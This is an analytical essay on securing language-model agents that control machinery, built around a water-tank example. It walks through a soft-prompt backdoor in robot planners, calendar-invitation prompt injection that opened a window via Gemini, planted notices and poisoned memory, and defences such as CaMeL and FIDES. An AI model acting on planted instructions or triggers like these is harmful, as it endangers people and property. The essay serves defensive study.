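*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) showed that a planner can pass its acceptance tests and still contain a trigger planted during training. The attack targets a common setup in which a general language model runs on a central server and each robot has its own soft prompt. A soft prompt is a list of learned numbers that goes to the model with every request and adapts it to one kind of work, such as kitchen tasks.

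The attack poisoned the training of the soft prompt and left the central model unchanged. The planner worked normally until a request contained a chosen nonsense word, which made it produce a harmful plan. In tests on seven open models with two trigger words each, the attack's success rate was between 97.3% and 100% when the request contained a trigger. Without one, harmful steps almost never appeared. In a household simulator, the planners' success rate on ordinary tasks stayed about the same on average. With Llama 2, for example, it was 68.8% before the attack and 70.7% after.

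The scores include partial credit for incomplete plans. The usual target had three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut a hand), and a plan with two of them counted as two-thirds of a success. If every incomplete plan lacked just one step, a score of 97.3% would mean that 8.1% of the plans were incomplete. In this worst case, about 92% still contained the whole attack.

These figures are for written plans for household tasks, not movements. The team also gave one demonstration on a real robot arm with toy objects. When they added a trigger word to a request to serve an apple, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, took the knife and "cut" a toy hand.

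To use this attack, someone must supply the training data or have access to the tuning process. The study also assumes that they know the model's architecture and internal values at that stage. Once the robot is in use, they must get the trigger word into a request, but they do not need to alter the robot or the central model. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers the attack practical because many robotics companies rely on models trained by third parties, according to Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*.

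At the tank, a dishonest supplier might plant the trigger and later send it in a maintenance e-mail. The trigger is a nonsense word that contains no instruction, so a filter for planted instructions would probably let it through. It is less clear whether the trigger would work in the middle of a long e-mail, since Al Nahian and colleagues added it to short task descriptions.

The last step of the harmful plan was, in plain words, to cut a hand, so anyone who read the plan before the robot started would have noticed. A vision-language-action model with a trigger would give no such warning. Ma and colleagues describe a version of the attack for these models in which the trigger is a physical object in the robot's workspace.

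### Sensible plans and changing conditions

A plan can be dangerous even when nobody has tampered with the model and every step makes sense. Ma and colleagues distinguish semantic correctness, meaning that a plan is logical and matches the user's intention, from physical safety, which depends on things like force, friction and timing. A robot told to grasp a fragile glass quickly may interpret the request correctly but still drop the glass if it accelerates harder than the friction of its grip allows.

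Ma and colleagues attribute much of this gap to training, because text about pushing and lifting seldom mentions where the hand touched the object, how hard it pressed or how slippery the surface was. A better model may make better guesses, and Claude did slow the arm when the prompt mentioned a person. But some necessary facts are not in the input, such as the weight of a closed box in a photograph.

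The same command can also have different effects at different times. Control engineers write this as

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

where s_t is the state of the system at time t, a_t is the action, and f is the physics that turns them into the next state. For the tank, the state includes the level and the position of the valve. Let p be 1 when the pump is running and 0 when it is off, and let v be 1 when the valve is open and 0 when it is closed. After m minutes, a level h becomes

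h + 0.25 × (p − v) × m

as long as the result is between 0 and 4 m. The command "run the pump for two minutes" changes nothing if the valve is open. With the valve closed, it raises the level from 3.0 to 3.5 m, which is harmless. If the level starts at 3.6 m, the same command makes the tank overflow after 96 seconds.

A list of safe commands is therefore incomplete unless it includes the conditions under which each one is safe. A check can also be out of date by the time the command runs. Suppose the pump is running with the valve closed, and at 3.4 m the agent asks to keep it on for another two minutes. The level would reach 3.9 m, so a supervisor could reasonably approve. But if the supervisor takes a minute to answer while the pump runs, the level is already 3.65 m when the two minutes start, and the tank overflows before they end. Ma and colleagues describe this timing mismatch in robots,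 where a language model may reconsider its plan only occasionally while the controller acts many times a second.

Information also gets lost between the plan and the motor. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey by Ma and colleagues, describes a system in which one part picks a goal, another works out a path, and a controller follows the path. The goal might be to pass a cup carefully because a child is nearby, but the controller receives only a series of points, without the reason for them. It can keep the arm within every limit on speed and force and still carry out a harmful goal. The survey includes no experiments of its own, but this argument needs little statistical support because it follows from what each part receives.

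### Permitted commands that flood the tank

The tank can overflow even if every command passes an accurate and up-to-date check. Suppose the level is 3.0 m, the outlet valve is open and the pump is off. The rules permit the agent to close the valve at this level so a technician can clean the pipe. They also permit it to run the pump for up to ten minutes, which is harmless while the valve is open.

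If the agent does both, the level rises by 0.25 m a minute and reaches the rim in four minutes, but the pump runs for another six. It delivers 5 cubic metres over the ten minutes. The tank has room for only 2, so the other 3 spill onto the floor.

The interlock described earlier, which stops the pump at 3.5 m when the outlet is shut, would end this after two minutes. Engineers can add it because the combination is easy to foresee, but an agent that composes its own plans can produce sequences that no HAZOP team discussed. A plant with 200 permitted commands has 19,900 possible pairs of commands and more than 1.3 million groups of three, without counting order or timing.

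Checking the predicted state is more practical than listing combinations. Before the pump starts, software could calculate that, with the outlet closed, the pump can safely run for only two minutes before the level reaches 3.5 m. The software must repeat the calculation before the valve closes. If the pump starts first, with the outlet open, a ten-minute run is safe when the software approves it, but closing the valve during that run causes the flood. The check must therefore account for every action already under way. This is simple for one tank with two controls, but for a robot in a kitchen, the software would need a model of every object the robot might move.

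There is little published evidence on how individually harmless steps can combine to cause harm. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that steps which each looked harmless led to harmful results in simulators and on a real robot arm. Ranathunga and colleagues list sequences of individually compliant tool calls as a separate class of attack, but they did not carry one out. Popular Science gives an everyday example from the *MuTRAP* researchers, in which a robot puts someone's medicine in a cardboard box and later throws the box away. Their defence system, PROTEA, reviews each step in the light of earlier ones.

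The flood could also happen without an attacker. A technician could e-mail a request to close the outlet when the plant's schedule includes ten minutes of pumping. Both instructions are genuine, and each would pass a check of its sender and content. In a conventional plant, an operator would probably receive the e-mail and check the pump before closing the valve. Here, the agent receives the e-mail and controls both the pump and the valve.

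## What changes when one agent spans several layers

The e-mail that helped flood the tank arrived through the office network, where a water company expects messages from strangers. The valve is part of the equipment the company protects most. A conventional plant keeps several boundaries between the office network and the valve, but the tank agent is connected to both. This weakens the checked-crossing assumption, that everything passing between layers goes through a boundary that can inspect it, and the independence assumption, that layers fail separately.

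### E-mail and the valve under Biba's rules

Suppose the engineers give e-mail integrity level 1, because anyone can send it, and the outlet valve level 3, because a wrong position can cause a flood. Under Biba's strict policy, the agent can read e-mail only if its own level is 1 or lower, and it can move the valve only if its level is 3 or higher, so no level lets it do both.

The low-water-mark policy lets the agent start at level 3 and read anything. The first e-mail it reads lowers its level to 1, and it may not move the valve again until it restarts. If the pump has the same level as the valve, the agent also loses permission to stop the pump. An agent that opened its mail while filling the tank, with the water at 3.0 m, would then not be allowed to move the valve or stop the pump in the four minutes before the water reached the rim. Camera images would lower the agent's level just as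 e-mail does, since a stranger can put a notice in view.

| Biba's policy | Can the agent read e-mail? | Can it move the valve? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, agent at level 1 | Yes | No |
| Strict, agent at level 3 | No | Yes |
| Low-water-mark, starting at level 3 | Yes | Only until it opens an e-mail |
| Ring | Yes | Yes |

Only the ring policy permits the whole job, but it relies on the program to process its input correctly, and nobody can certify that a language model reading free text will do so. The engineers could also relabel e-mail as level 3 to satisfy the rules, but Biba's guarantee holds only if the labels are correct.

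Firewalls do not detect this conflict, because each message looks normal. The mail gateway passes an ordinary-looking e-mail, and the plant's firewall passes a permitted command from an authorised agent. The e-mail influences the command inside the model, which neither device can inspect. Engineers could give the agent its own zone, with one conduit to the mail server and another to the controller, and inspect all the traffic in both. They might still not know which sentence in an e-mail led to which command.

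### Three routes through one robot

To find where such influence can enter, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, mapped the data flows of a ground robot controlled with a language model. A server near the robot gathers sensor data, builds the prompts and turns the model's plans into commands. The model itself runs in a provider's cloud. The map has two trust boundaries, one around the server and one around the robot, and data cross them at six places:

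- between the user and the server
- between the server and the cloud model
- from a fixed camera in the workspace to the server
- between outside data services and the server, or between those services and the cloud model
- between the server and the robot, over a wireless link
- between the robot and its surroundings

At each crossing, the researchers looked for attacks on networks, on machine perception, and through language, such as prompt injection, and found them at the same crossings. The wireless link, for example, can carry altered commands, manipulated sensor data, and the text of a sign that the robot's camera has captured. A company that assigns networks to one team and models to another could easily overlook how these attacks combine.

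Nagaraja and colleagues then traced three chains of events from an outside attacker to an unsafe movement.

| Where the attack starts | Path to the robot | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction that a user types | Server, cloud model, server, robot | No component independently checks whether the plan is safe |
| Text or a pattern in front of the fixed camera | Camera, server, cloud model, server, robot | A picture becomes words that the model can follow as an instruction |
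| A reply from an outside service that the cloud model consults | Cloud model, server, robot | The exchange takes place where the operator's server cannot observe it |

In the typed-instruction chain, the server checks the form of the request and later the form of the plan, but not the meaning of either, so safety depends entirely on the model refusing. This weakness arises partly because the map includes no safety check between the plan and the motors. In the analysis, the attack succeeds only if three conditions all hold, and missing validation is one of them. At the tank, the interlock that stops the pump at 3.5 m would break the chain, but some real robots have had no check strong enough to break it. Nagaraja and colleagues cite the RoboPAIR attacks by Robey and colleagues, which produced harmful actions on a robot, and the BadRobot study, which had similar results on several robotic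 systems.

The evidence cited for the camera chain comes from experiments in which instructions embedded in images took control of a model's output. Burbano and colleagues tested more of the chain by using printed signs to change the commands for a small robot car.

The chain through the provider's systems fits the checked-crossing assumption least well. Suppose the tank agent's model can search the web from inside the provider's data centre. While planning to fill the tank, it looks up the pump's manual and finds a page, planted by an attacker, claiming that the manufacturer has withdrawn the high-level limit. The plant receives only the finished plan. Its firewall has handled one encrypted connection to an approved address, and its logs do not record the page. The operator could switch off the provider's search tool and send searches through the plant's own server instead. That would at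 least create a boundary, but someone would still have to judge the text that crossed it.

Nagaraja and colleagues did not test the chains on a robot, which they name as a next step, but they link each one to published attacks. They also leave out poisoned training data and groups of robots. They found that no part of the mapped system keeps tamper-evident logs, which may matter a lot after an accident. Investigators could not reliably tell whether an operator's instruction, the model's plan, a sensor reading or an altered message had caused the robot's movement.

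### The calendar invitation that opened a window

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested a route of this kind on Google's Gemini assistants, which were already in use. They attacked their own accounts and devices. In these assistants, a central model called the orchestrator plans each task and calls smaller agents that handle the calendar, e-mail, home devices or phone apps.

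Google had separated the smaller agents from one another. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working text stayed private. The orchestrator received only the agent's output.

The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned the titles, as it should, and the attacker's text reached the orchestrator as part of an ordinary answer. The victim then thanked the assistant, and the orchestrator called the home agent, which opened a window. In other demonstrations, the home agent switched on a boiler or the lights. The separation between the agents worked as designed, because the calendar agent never started the home agent. But the design had to let the calendar agent send output to the orchestrator, and that output included the attacker's text.

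An attacker needed little more than the victim's e-mail address. A strict calendar setting could block invitations from strangers, but probably not those from a colleague or a former partner. The paper describes 14 scenarios, including deleting appointments, stealing e-mail subjects and streaming live video from the victim's phone. One scenario, planting false information in long-term memory, relies on another researcher's earlier demonstration. The experiments show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed.

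Nassi and colleagues rated the risks with a method adapted from a car-security standard. The impact of a threat is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy scores. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. By the paper's criteria, the home attacks score as follows:

| Factor | What the attack needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
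| Equipment | A laptop | 3 |
| Expertise | The skills of a computer science graduate | 2 |
| Opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's e-mail address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User's part | A routine question | 2 |

The average of 2.5 falls in the "very likely" category, which begins at 2.4. The team rated the window attack critical and the boiler and light attacks high. The window attack's rating came from its privacy score, because someone could photograph the occupant. Its safety score, for the risk of burglary, was one step lower.

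The paper rates 73% of the threats as high to critical, although its list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. The researchers then rescored the threats as if five proposed defences were in place, including stricter separation and user confirmation. The window attack's likelihood score fell to 1.17 (7 points divided by six factors), which counts as "unlikely", and its risk dropped to medium. The next likelihood category starts at 1.2, so one more point on any factor would have made the attack high risk. The lower scores also assume that an attacker would need months of work and a cluster of specialised processors. Nobody tested that assumption, and Nasr and colleagues' success against published defences is a reason to doubt it.

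The team reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring the user's confirmation for more sensitive operations, including device control and actions that span applications. This change matters most here because a person must now approve the action before instructions in a calendar entry can control a window. Google also improved its detection of suspicious links and malicious instructions, and reran the original attacks with many variations. That August, Google's Andy Wen called real-world cases of prompt injection "exceedingly rare", according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*.

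Five months later, the security company Miggo disclosed another attack through calendar invitations. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that text in an invitation's description could lead Gemini to reveal private meeting details. Google has since added further protections, according to Android Authority. The attack shows that planted calendar text could still influence Gemini after the earlier changes. It did not operate any home devices, so it is not evidence that the confirmations for device control failed.

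### From a notice to the mail server

An attack can also start in the physical world and end in a digital system. Suppose someone tapes a notice beside the tank's gauge with an instruction to e-mail the maintenance schedule and the pump-house entry code to a certain address. The agent sees the notice through its camera, and it has access to the schedule, the code and an e-mail account. If it follows the instruction, the attacker gets both without accessing the company's network.

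Nagaraja and colleagues consider the possibility that an instruction planted at any crossing, including in a camera's view, could make the cloud model call an outside service and send it information from the prompt. The prompt is a good target because it contains the task, a description of the scene, the session history and the safety rules. In an ordinary plant, an attacker might have to break into several systems to get all of these.

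Layered plans offer little protection against attacks that travel from the plant to the office, because they mostly guard the opposite direction. A one-way gateway stops commands from reaching the plant but lets readings and images out. If the company moves the agent to the office side of the gateway, a malicious e-mail can no longer make the agent move the valve, but a malicious notice in front of the camera can still reach the agent, which has access to files and mail.

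There is less evidence for attacks in which physical text triggers digital actions than for attacks in which digital text moves equipment. The calendar study showed data theft, but those attacks began with an invitation or e-mail rather than a sign. An experiment with a printed notice, a camera and a working e-mail tool would be simple to set up and would answer much of the question.

### The confused deputy

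*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a problem like the tank agent's that appeared on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The company also let the compiler write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the same directory held the billing records.

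One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission to write in the directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

All the checks worked as designed. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Such a program is now called a confused deputy. The tank agent is one too, because it uses the operator's authority to act on an e-mail from someone with no right to move the valve.

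Hardy notes that the code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, an agent that reads e-mail and files reports might be fairly safe until someone adds a tool for the pump, even if the e-mail software stays the same. A review of the new tool alone would probably miss the problem.

Tymshare could have given the compiler a list of forbidden files, but the list would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. The company tried letting the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could give it one for the billing file only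 if the customer already had access to that file.

Capabilities would help the tank agent less than they helped the compiler. The compiler's code already kept its two jobs apart and only lacked a way to specify to the operating system which job a request belonged to. A language model processes the operator's order and the stranger's e-mail together. If the model holds a capability for the valve, the e-mail may cause the model to use it for the stranger's purpose. Capabilities can limit what the agent can reach, but something outside the model has to separate the two purposes.

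### Delegation to agents with more authority

An agent without a valve tool can still cause a flood if it can ask an agent that has one to act. Ranathunga and colleagues call this delegation-chain amplification. The possible harm depends on the most powerful agent an instruction can reach, not the first one to receive it. In the calendar study, the calendar agent could not open windows, but its output reached an orchestrator that could call the home agent.

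Suppose the water company splits the tank agent into a mail reader with authority 1, a planner with authority 2 and a valve agent with authority 3. A planted instruction that passes through all three can trigger actions that require authority 3, the maximum along the chain. To prevent this, the valve agent would have to treat the request as having authority 1, the minimum. This is Biba's low-water-mark rule again, and it would also block genuine maintenance requests.

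Ranathunga and colleagues propose that trust should not pass automatically from one agent to the next, and that each agent may delegate only part of its own authority. Under the second rule, a planner that starts with permission to use the valve can still pass that permission on while acting on a stranger's text, so each request also needs a reliable record of the text that led to it. The researchers mapped their proposal onto a robot-arm system, but their experiment measured the arm's speed and did not test the delegation rules.

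Delegation is even harder to limit when agents find one another automatically. *Internet of Agents* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes networks in which gateways advertise what each agent can do and match agents to tasks, including across organisations. In such a network, the tank's engineers could not be sure which agents a request might reach, because another company could connect a new one at any time.

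### False premises in memory

An attacker's instruction can spread to other agents through delegation and persist into later tasks through stored memory. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that text saved in session memory can affect the model each time the server adds it to a new prompt. The attacker needs no further access once the text is saved. A poisoned calendar event may likewise take effect whenever the user asks about upcoming appointments, although *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that this is not guaranteed.

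A false claim stored in an agent's memory may be more useful to an attacker than a stored command. On Monday, the tank agent receives an e-mail claiming that a repair has reversed the valve's position signal, so that "closed" now means "open". The agent saves this as a maintenance note. On Thursday, the schedule calls for ten minutes of pumping, which is permitted only with the valve open. The signal correctly shows that the valve is closed, but because of the note the agent reads it as open and starts the pump. With the water at 3.0 m, the tank overflows in four minutes unless an interlock or the float switch stops the pump.

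A filter that checks new input finds nothing on Thursday because no suspicious message arrives that day, and Monday's e-mail contained no command to start the pump. Restarting the agent under the low-water-mark policy also does not protect against the note, unless the memory records the note's origin. If the software labels the note as level 1, reading it lowers the agent's level again. Without that label, a restarted agent at level 3 accepts the stranger's claim as its own knowledge.

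Keeping the label can make memory much less useful. Suppose the agent condenses 99 reliable readings and one e-mail into a summary. Under the low-water-mark rule, the summary gets level 1, and so does every later summary based on it. The engineers can avoid this by storing readings and e-mails separately, but combining the two was one reason to install the agent.

### What a bypass does to the arithmetic

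As in the earlier example of defence in depth, three independent barriers that each let through 10% of attacks let through 0.1% together. Now suppose that 20% of attacks go through an agent that bypasses the barriers, and that all of these succeed. The share that gets through is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.2008

or about 20.1%, roughly 200 times as much as before. These figures are illustrative, and a real plant would have trouble measuring any of them. They do show where an improvement would help.

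| Change | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 20.1% |
| Each barrier lets through 5% instead of 10% | 20.0% |
| The agent resists 90% of the attacks sent through it | 2.1% |
| The agent resists 99% of them | 0.28% |

Stronger barriers hardly matter if attackers can easily go around them. A more resistant model helps a great deal, but the table assumes that only a fifth of attackers use the agent, and attackers can choose their route. If they all go through an agent that resists 99% of attacks, 1% get through, ten times the rate for the three barriers. To match those barriers, the agent would have to resist 99.9% of attacks. Claude Opus 5 came close to that on a single attempt but not over repeated attempts, and those tests did not involve a plant.

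Adding a second model as a checker may help less than expected, because text that misleads one model may also mislead the other. Suppose each model lets through 10% of attacks. If they failed independently, only 1% of attacks would get past both. But if 80% of the attacks that mislead the agent also get past the checker, 8% get past both (0.1 × 0.8). Miggo reported a similar failure in Gemini, where a separate detection model let through a malicious invitation because the instructions in it appeared safe (TechBriefly, *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors*, 2026).

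Robot designers have a similar problem with backup parts, which may share software, communication links, calibration or power. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, adds that parts that pass their own checks can still make an unsafe system if their assumptions are incompatible. At the water company, the designers of the mail filter may have assumed that a person would read each message before anything happened, and the designers of the controller may have assumed that a trained operator had considered each command. Both assumptions were reasonable until one agent took over both reading the messages and issuing the commands.

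### Workstations and people already span layers

Plants already contain machines whose failure could defeat several layers at once, as the tank agent's could. An engineering workstation can rewrite a controller's program, and a supervisory server may exchange data with several levels. These machines are valuable targets. Stuxnet, for example, reached the controllers at Natanz through Windows computers used to program them.

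But a workstation that displays an e-mail does not carry out the requests in it. To move the valve, an attacker has to run a program on the workstation, steal a login or deceive the person using it. A supervisory server accepts messages in fixed formats, and its maker can repair a bug that lets malformed data run as code. Neither machine follows instructions in arbitrary text or images. Ranathunga and colleagues note that industrial security standards primarily assume deterministic control logic, in which the same input always produces the same output.

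Plants can also treat workstations as dangerous exceptions by keeping them off e-mail and connecting them to controllers only for maintenance. An agent that can reach the same systems should face at least the same restrictions. But the tank agent cannot do its job under those restrictions, because it has to read e-mail and connect to the pump more than occasionally.

Like the agent, a human operator reads e-mail, looks at notices and opens valves. Attackers often deceive people, who may be tired or in a hurry, and nobody can certify that a person will respond correctly to every possible message. No study described here has compared operators and models on the same plant task, so it would be wrong to assume that the model is always easier to fool.

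Human operators and agents still differ in practice. An operator can walk to the tank or telephone the technician, while an agent can make only the checks that its tools allow. A trick that works on one operator may fail on the next. But if a company installs the same model at 200 sites, one deceptive notice may fool the agent at many of them, and an attacker can practise on another copy of the model first. Someone who sends the same e-mail to 200 operators also runs a fair risk that one of them will report it.

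### Integrity inside the agent's loop

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan make a broader argument based on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots. Traditional OODA analysis assumes trusted inputs and outputs. An AI agent has to observe untrusted sources to be useful, so an attacker can supply some of the observations it acts on.

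Schneier and Raghavan argue that prompt injection is an architectural problem because nothing inside a language model marks which tokens have authority. Attackers can copy the markers that developers add, or claim a higher priority for their own text. Adding a second model gives them another target. The planted text then stays in the conversation history for later turns. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that developers have to build integrity into the architecture, and that current agents can be at most two of fast, smart and secure.

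The argument about authority fits the tank agent well. Biba's labels belong to files and programs, and they no longer apply once the model combines the operator's order with a stranger's e-mail. Schneier and Raghavan also note that text is not bound by physics. Software can check a level reading against the flow through the pump, but no physical limit, such as a maximum rate of change, applies to an e-mail about a broken valve. An engineer can test the e-mail's claim against other evidence, but no formula covers every claim an e-mail might make.

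Schneier and Raghavan's essay goes too far when it states that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". One reader objected that shops and hospitals depend on fallible people and still work fairly well. Engineers also build dependable systems from imperfect parts, such as the tank's three level sensors, as long as the parts fail independently. The claim is therefore strongest where one model controls every step, and weaker where a separate device can stop the machinery.

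The choice between fast, smart and secure also depends on the process. A half-full tank takes eight minutes to overflow, which leaves time for an operator to review an unusual command before the pump starts. At 3.9 m only 24 seconds remain, so an operator's approval to stop the pump would probably come too late. The company could require approval for every pump start but have the controller stop the pump automatically at 3.5 m, so that stopping doesn't have to wait for approval.

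## Keeping untrusted input from choosing the action

When an operator has to approve each pump start, a stranger's e-mail can no longer start the pump by itself. Software can provide similar protection without a person approving every step. It records where each piece of data came from and refuses any command that depends on data not allowed to influence it. Unlike detectors and special training, this works even if the model fails to recognise an attack.

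### Labels on data

Since nobody can tell which input led a model to a given output, information-flow designs assume that every input influenced it. Each input gets a label with its source and integrity level, and anything computed from several inputs gets the lowest of their levels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to everything the model produces. An action with serious consequences is then allowed only if the output requesting it meets a minimum integrity level.

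Suppose an order the operator gives at the tank has trust level 3, sensor readings have level 2 and e-mail has level 1, and the pump accepts only commands of level 3. If the model receives all three inputs, its output has level min(3, 2, 1) = 1, and the software refuses to start the pump. Without the e-mail, the output would have level 2, which is still too low. Some check has to raise the readings to level 3 before the pump can respond to them.

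This is Biba's low-water-mark policy applied to a model's input, and it again blocks a lot of useful work. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft measured the loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat software. An agent using GPT-4o completed 93.3% of the chat tasks without label enforcement, but only 20% with it. Reading a single message that a stranger could have written lowers the level of the whole conversation. Later designs avoid this by keeping untrusted data away from the model that chooses the actions.

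### CaMeL, step by step

Simon Willison proposed in 2023 that an agent should use two language models, one that plans and has tools, and one that reads untrusted text and has none. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a task in which the agent looks up Bob's e-mail address in a channel's messages and sends him the time of a meeting.

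1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends the note.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them in a variable whose contents the planning model never receives.
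3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns an address, and the interpreter stores it in another variable.
4. Each variable carries a record of its sources and of who may read it. Anything computed from the variable inherits that record.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the values and their records, and then allows or denies the call.

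An instruction planted in the messages to delete the channel cannot add a step to the program, because the program is written before the interpreter fetches the messages. But planted text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy can block any address that came from an untrusted source, but it would also block Bob's real address if that came from the same messages.

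The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features inherited from Python, such as dynamic typing and exceptions, make it hard to prove how information flows through a program. It recommends a language designed for security instead.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss of performance on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. Across five models and 112 tasks, running CaMeL in every agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL's planning model has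 to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so the researchers also had to add a full description of the output format to every tool.

To measure security, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases per model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
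| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, which reduces the number of tasks completed. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the attacks may have been too weak, and attackers who adapt have broken many defences that did well against fixed attacks. CaMeL may still be worth using because no wording can add a step to a program that is already written.

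The attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the boundary between two agents. In one demonstration, the user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants, and the database contained a planted instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the text as untrusted data. Although each agent was secure on its own, the attack succeeded because the coordinator put the summary into a sentence addressed to the notification agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's instruction and sent the extra e-mail.

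Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting every request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change no attack succeeded, and the completion rate on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

### Microsoft's FIDES and Meta's Rule of Two

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, chooses its steps one at a time instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns a result, FIDES hides only the parts whose labels would lower the planning model's level. For example, the model might receive the trusted fields of an e-mail, with variable names in place of the subject and body. It can pass these variables to other tools or have a quarantined model answer a question about them.

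The answer can be limited to a fixed format, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues include the format in the label because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. A policy can then let such an answer influence an action while rejecting free text from the same source. This is a limited form of endorsement. The benchmark runs did not include it, so the results below cover only hidden variables and label checks.

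| Tasks completed with GPT-4o, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Plain agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The team counted 152 successful attacks against the plain agent and none against FIDES with label checks. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the planning model could still open a hidden variable and act on its contents. Some of the lost tasks failed because GPT-4o, an old model, mishandled variable names. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the result for travel from 41% to 68%.

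Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for designers and needs no special interpreter. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties must have human approval or another reliable check. The tank agent has them all. Accepting e-mail only from known senders would not remove the first property, because a stranger could still put a notice in front of the camera. The company would have to keep both e-mail and camera input from affecting the pump or have an operator approve the agent's commands to it.

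The rule is easy to apply in a design review, but it covers only a single session. A false maintenance note saved on Monday could enter a new session on Thursday, and a designer might trust it because it came from the agent's own memory. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm warnings without thinking. Hatami and colleagues say that deepfakes could also give them convincing false evidence for an unsafe command.

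### The tank agent in two parts

Suppose the engineers split the tank agent into a reader and an actor. The reader receives the e-mail and camera images and has no tools or lasting memory. The actor controls the pump and valve and receives the operator's order, but never an e-mail or an image. Simple software between them discards everything the reader sends except a water level from 0.00 to 4.00 m or one of four words about the latest e-mail: "none", "cleaning", "leak" or "unclear".

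The reader can therefore send one of 405 messages (401 numbers and 4 words). A notice with an order to fill the tank might take over the reader completely, but none of the 405 messages means "fill the tank". Nor can any of them convey the false claim that a repair has reversed the valve signal. An order to e-mail the pump-house code fails because the reader cannot send mail. An engineer can work out how the actor would respond to each message in each state of the tank, much as Clark and Wilson required of a certified procedure.

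The reader can still pass on a false number. An attacker could write in the notice that the gauge is faulty and the true level is 1.00 m. If the reader then reports 1.00 when the water is at 3.9 m, the message has the right form, and an actor that relies on it may flood the tank. The split turns a planted instruction into a false reading, which is easier to deal with because software can compare a number with other measurements.

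Counting bits, as FIDES does, is less useful for machinery than for e-mail. Each of the reader's messages carries fewer than nine bits, which is too few for a written instruction. But if the reader also reported whether the valve was open, one wrong bit could flood the tank. An attacker who controlled the reader for an hour could run the pump at will by reporting a low level to start it and a high level to stop it.

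Later changes can easily undo the split. If someone adds a "remarks" field so that the reader can pass on useful details, the actor receives free text again. The planted text then reaches the actor the same way it reached the notification agent.

### Endorsing a reading

The remedy for false numbers is endorsement, which means raising a number's level only after it passes defined checks. A number from the reader starts at level 1, and one from a level sensor starts at level 2. Either must reach level 3 before it can start the pump. Each of the three checks below misses some false values.

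| Check | At the tank | False values that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between separate sensors | A pressure gauge, an ultrasonic sensor and the camera, on separate cables, agree to within 0.2 m | The same error in all three, or an error too small to notice |
| Signed origin | Each device signs its reading, the time and a counter | An error that arose before the device signed the reading |
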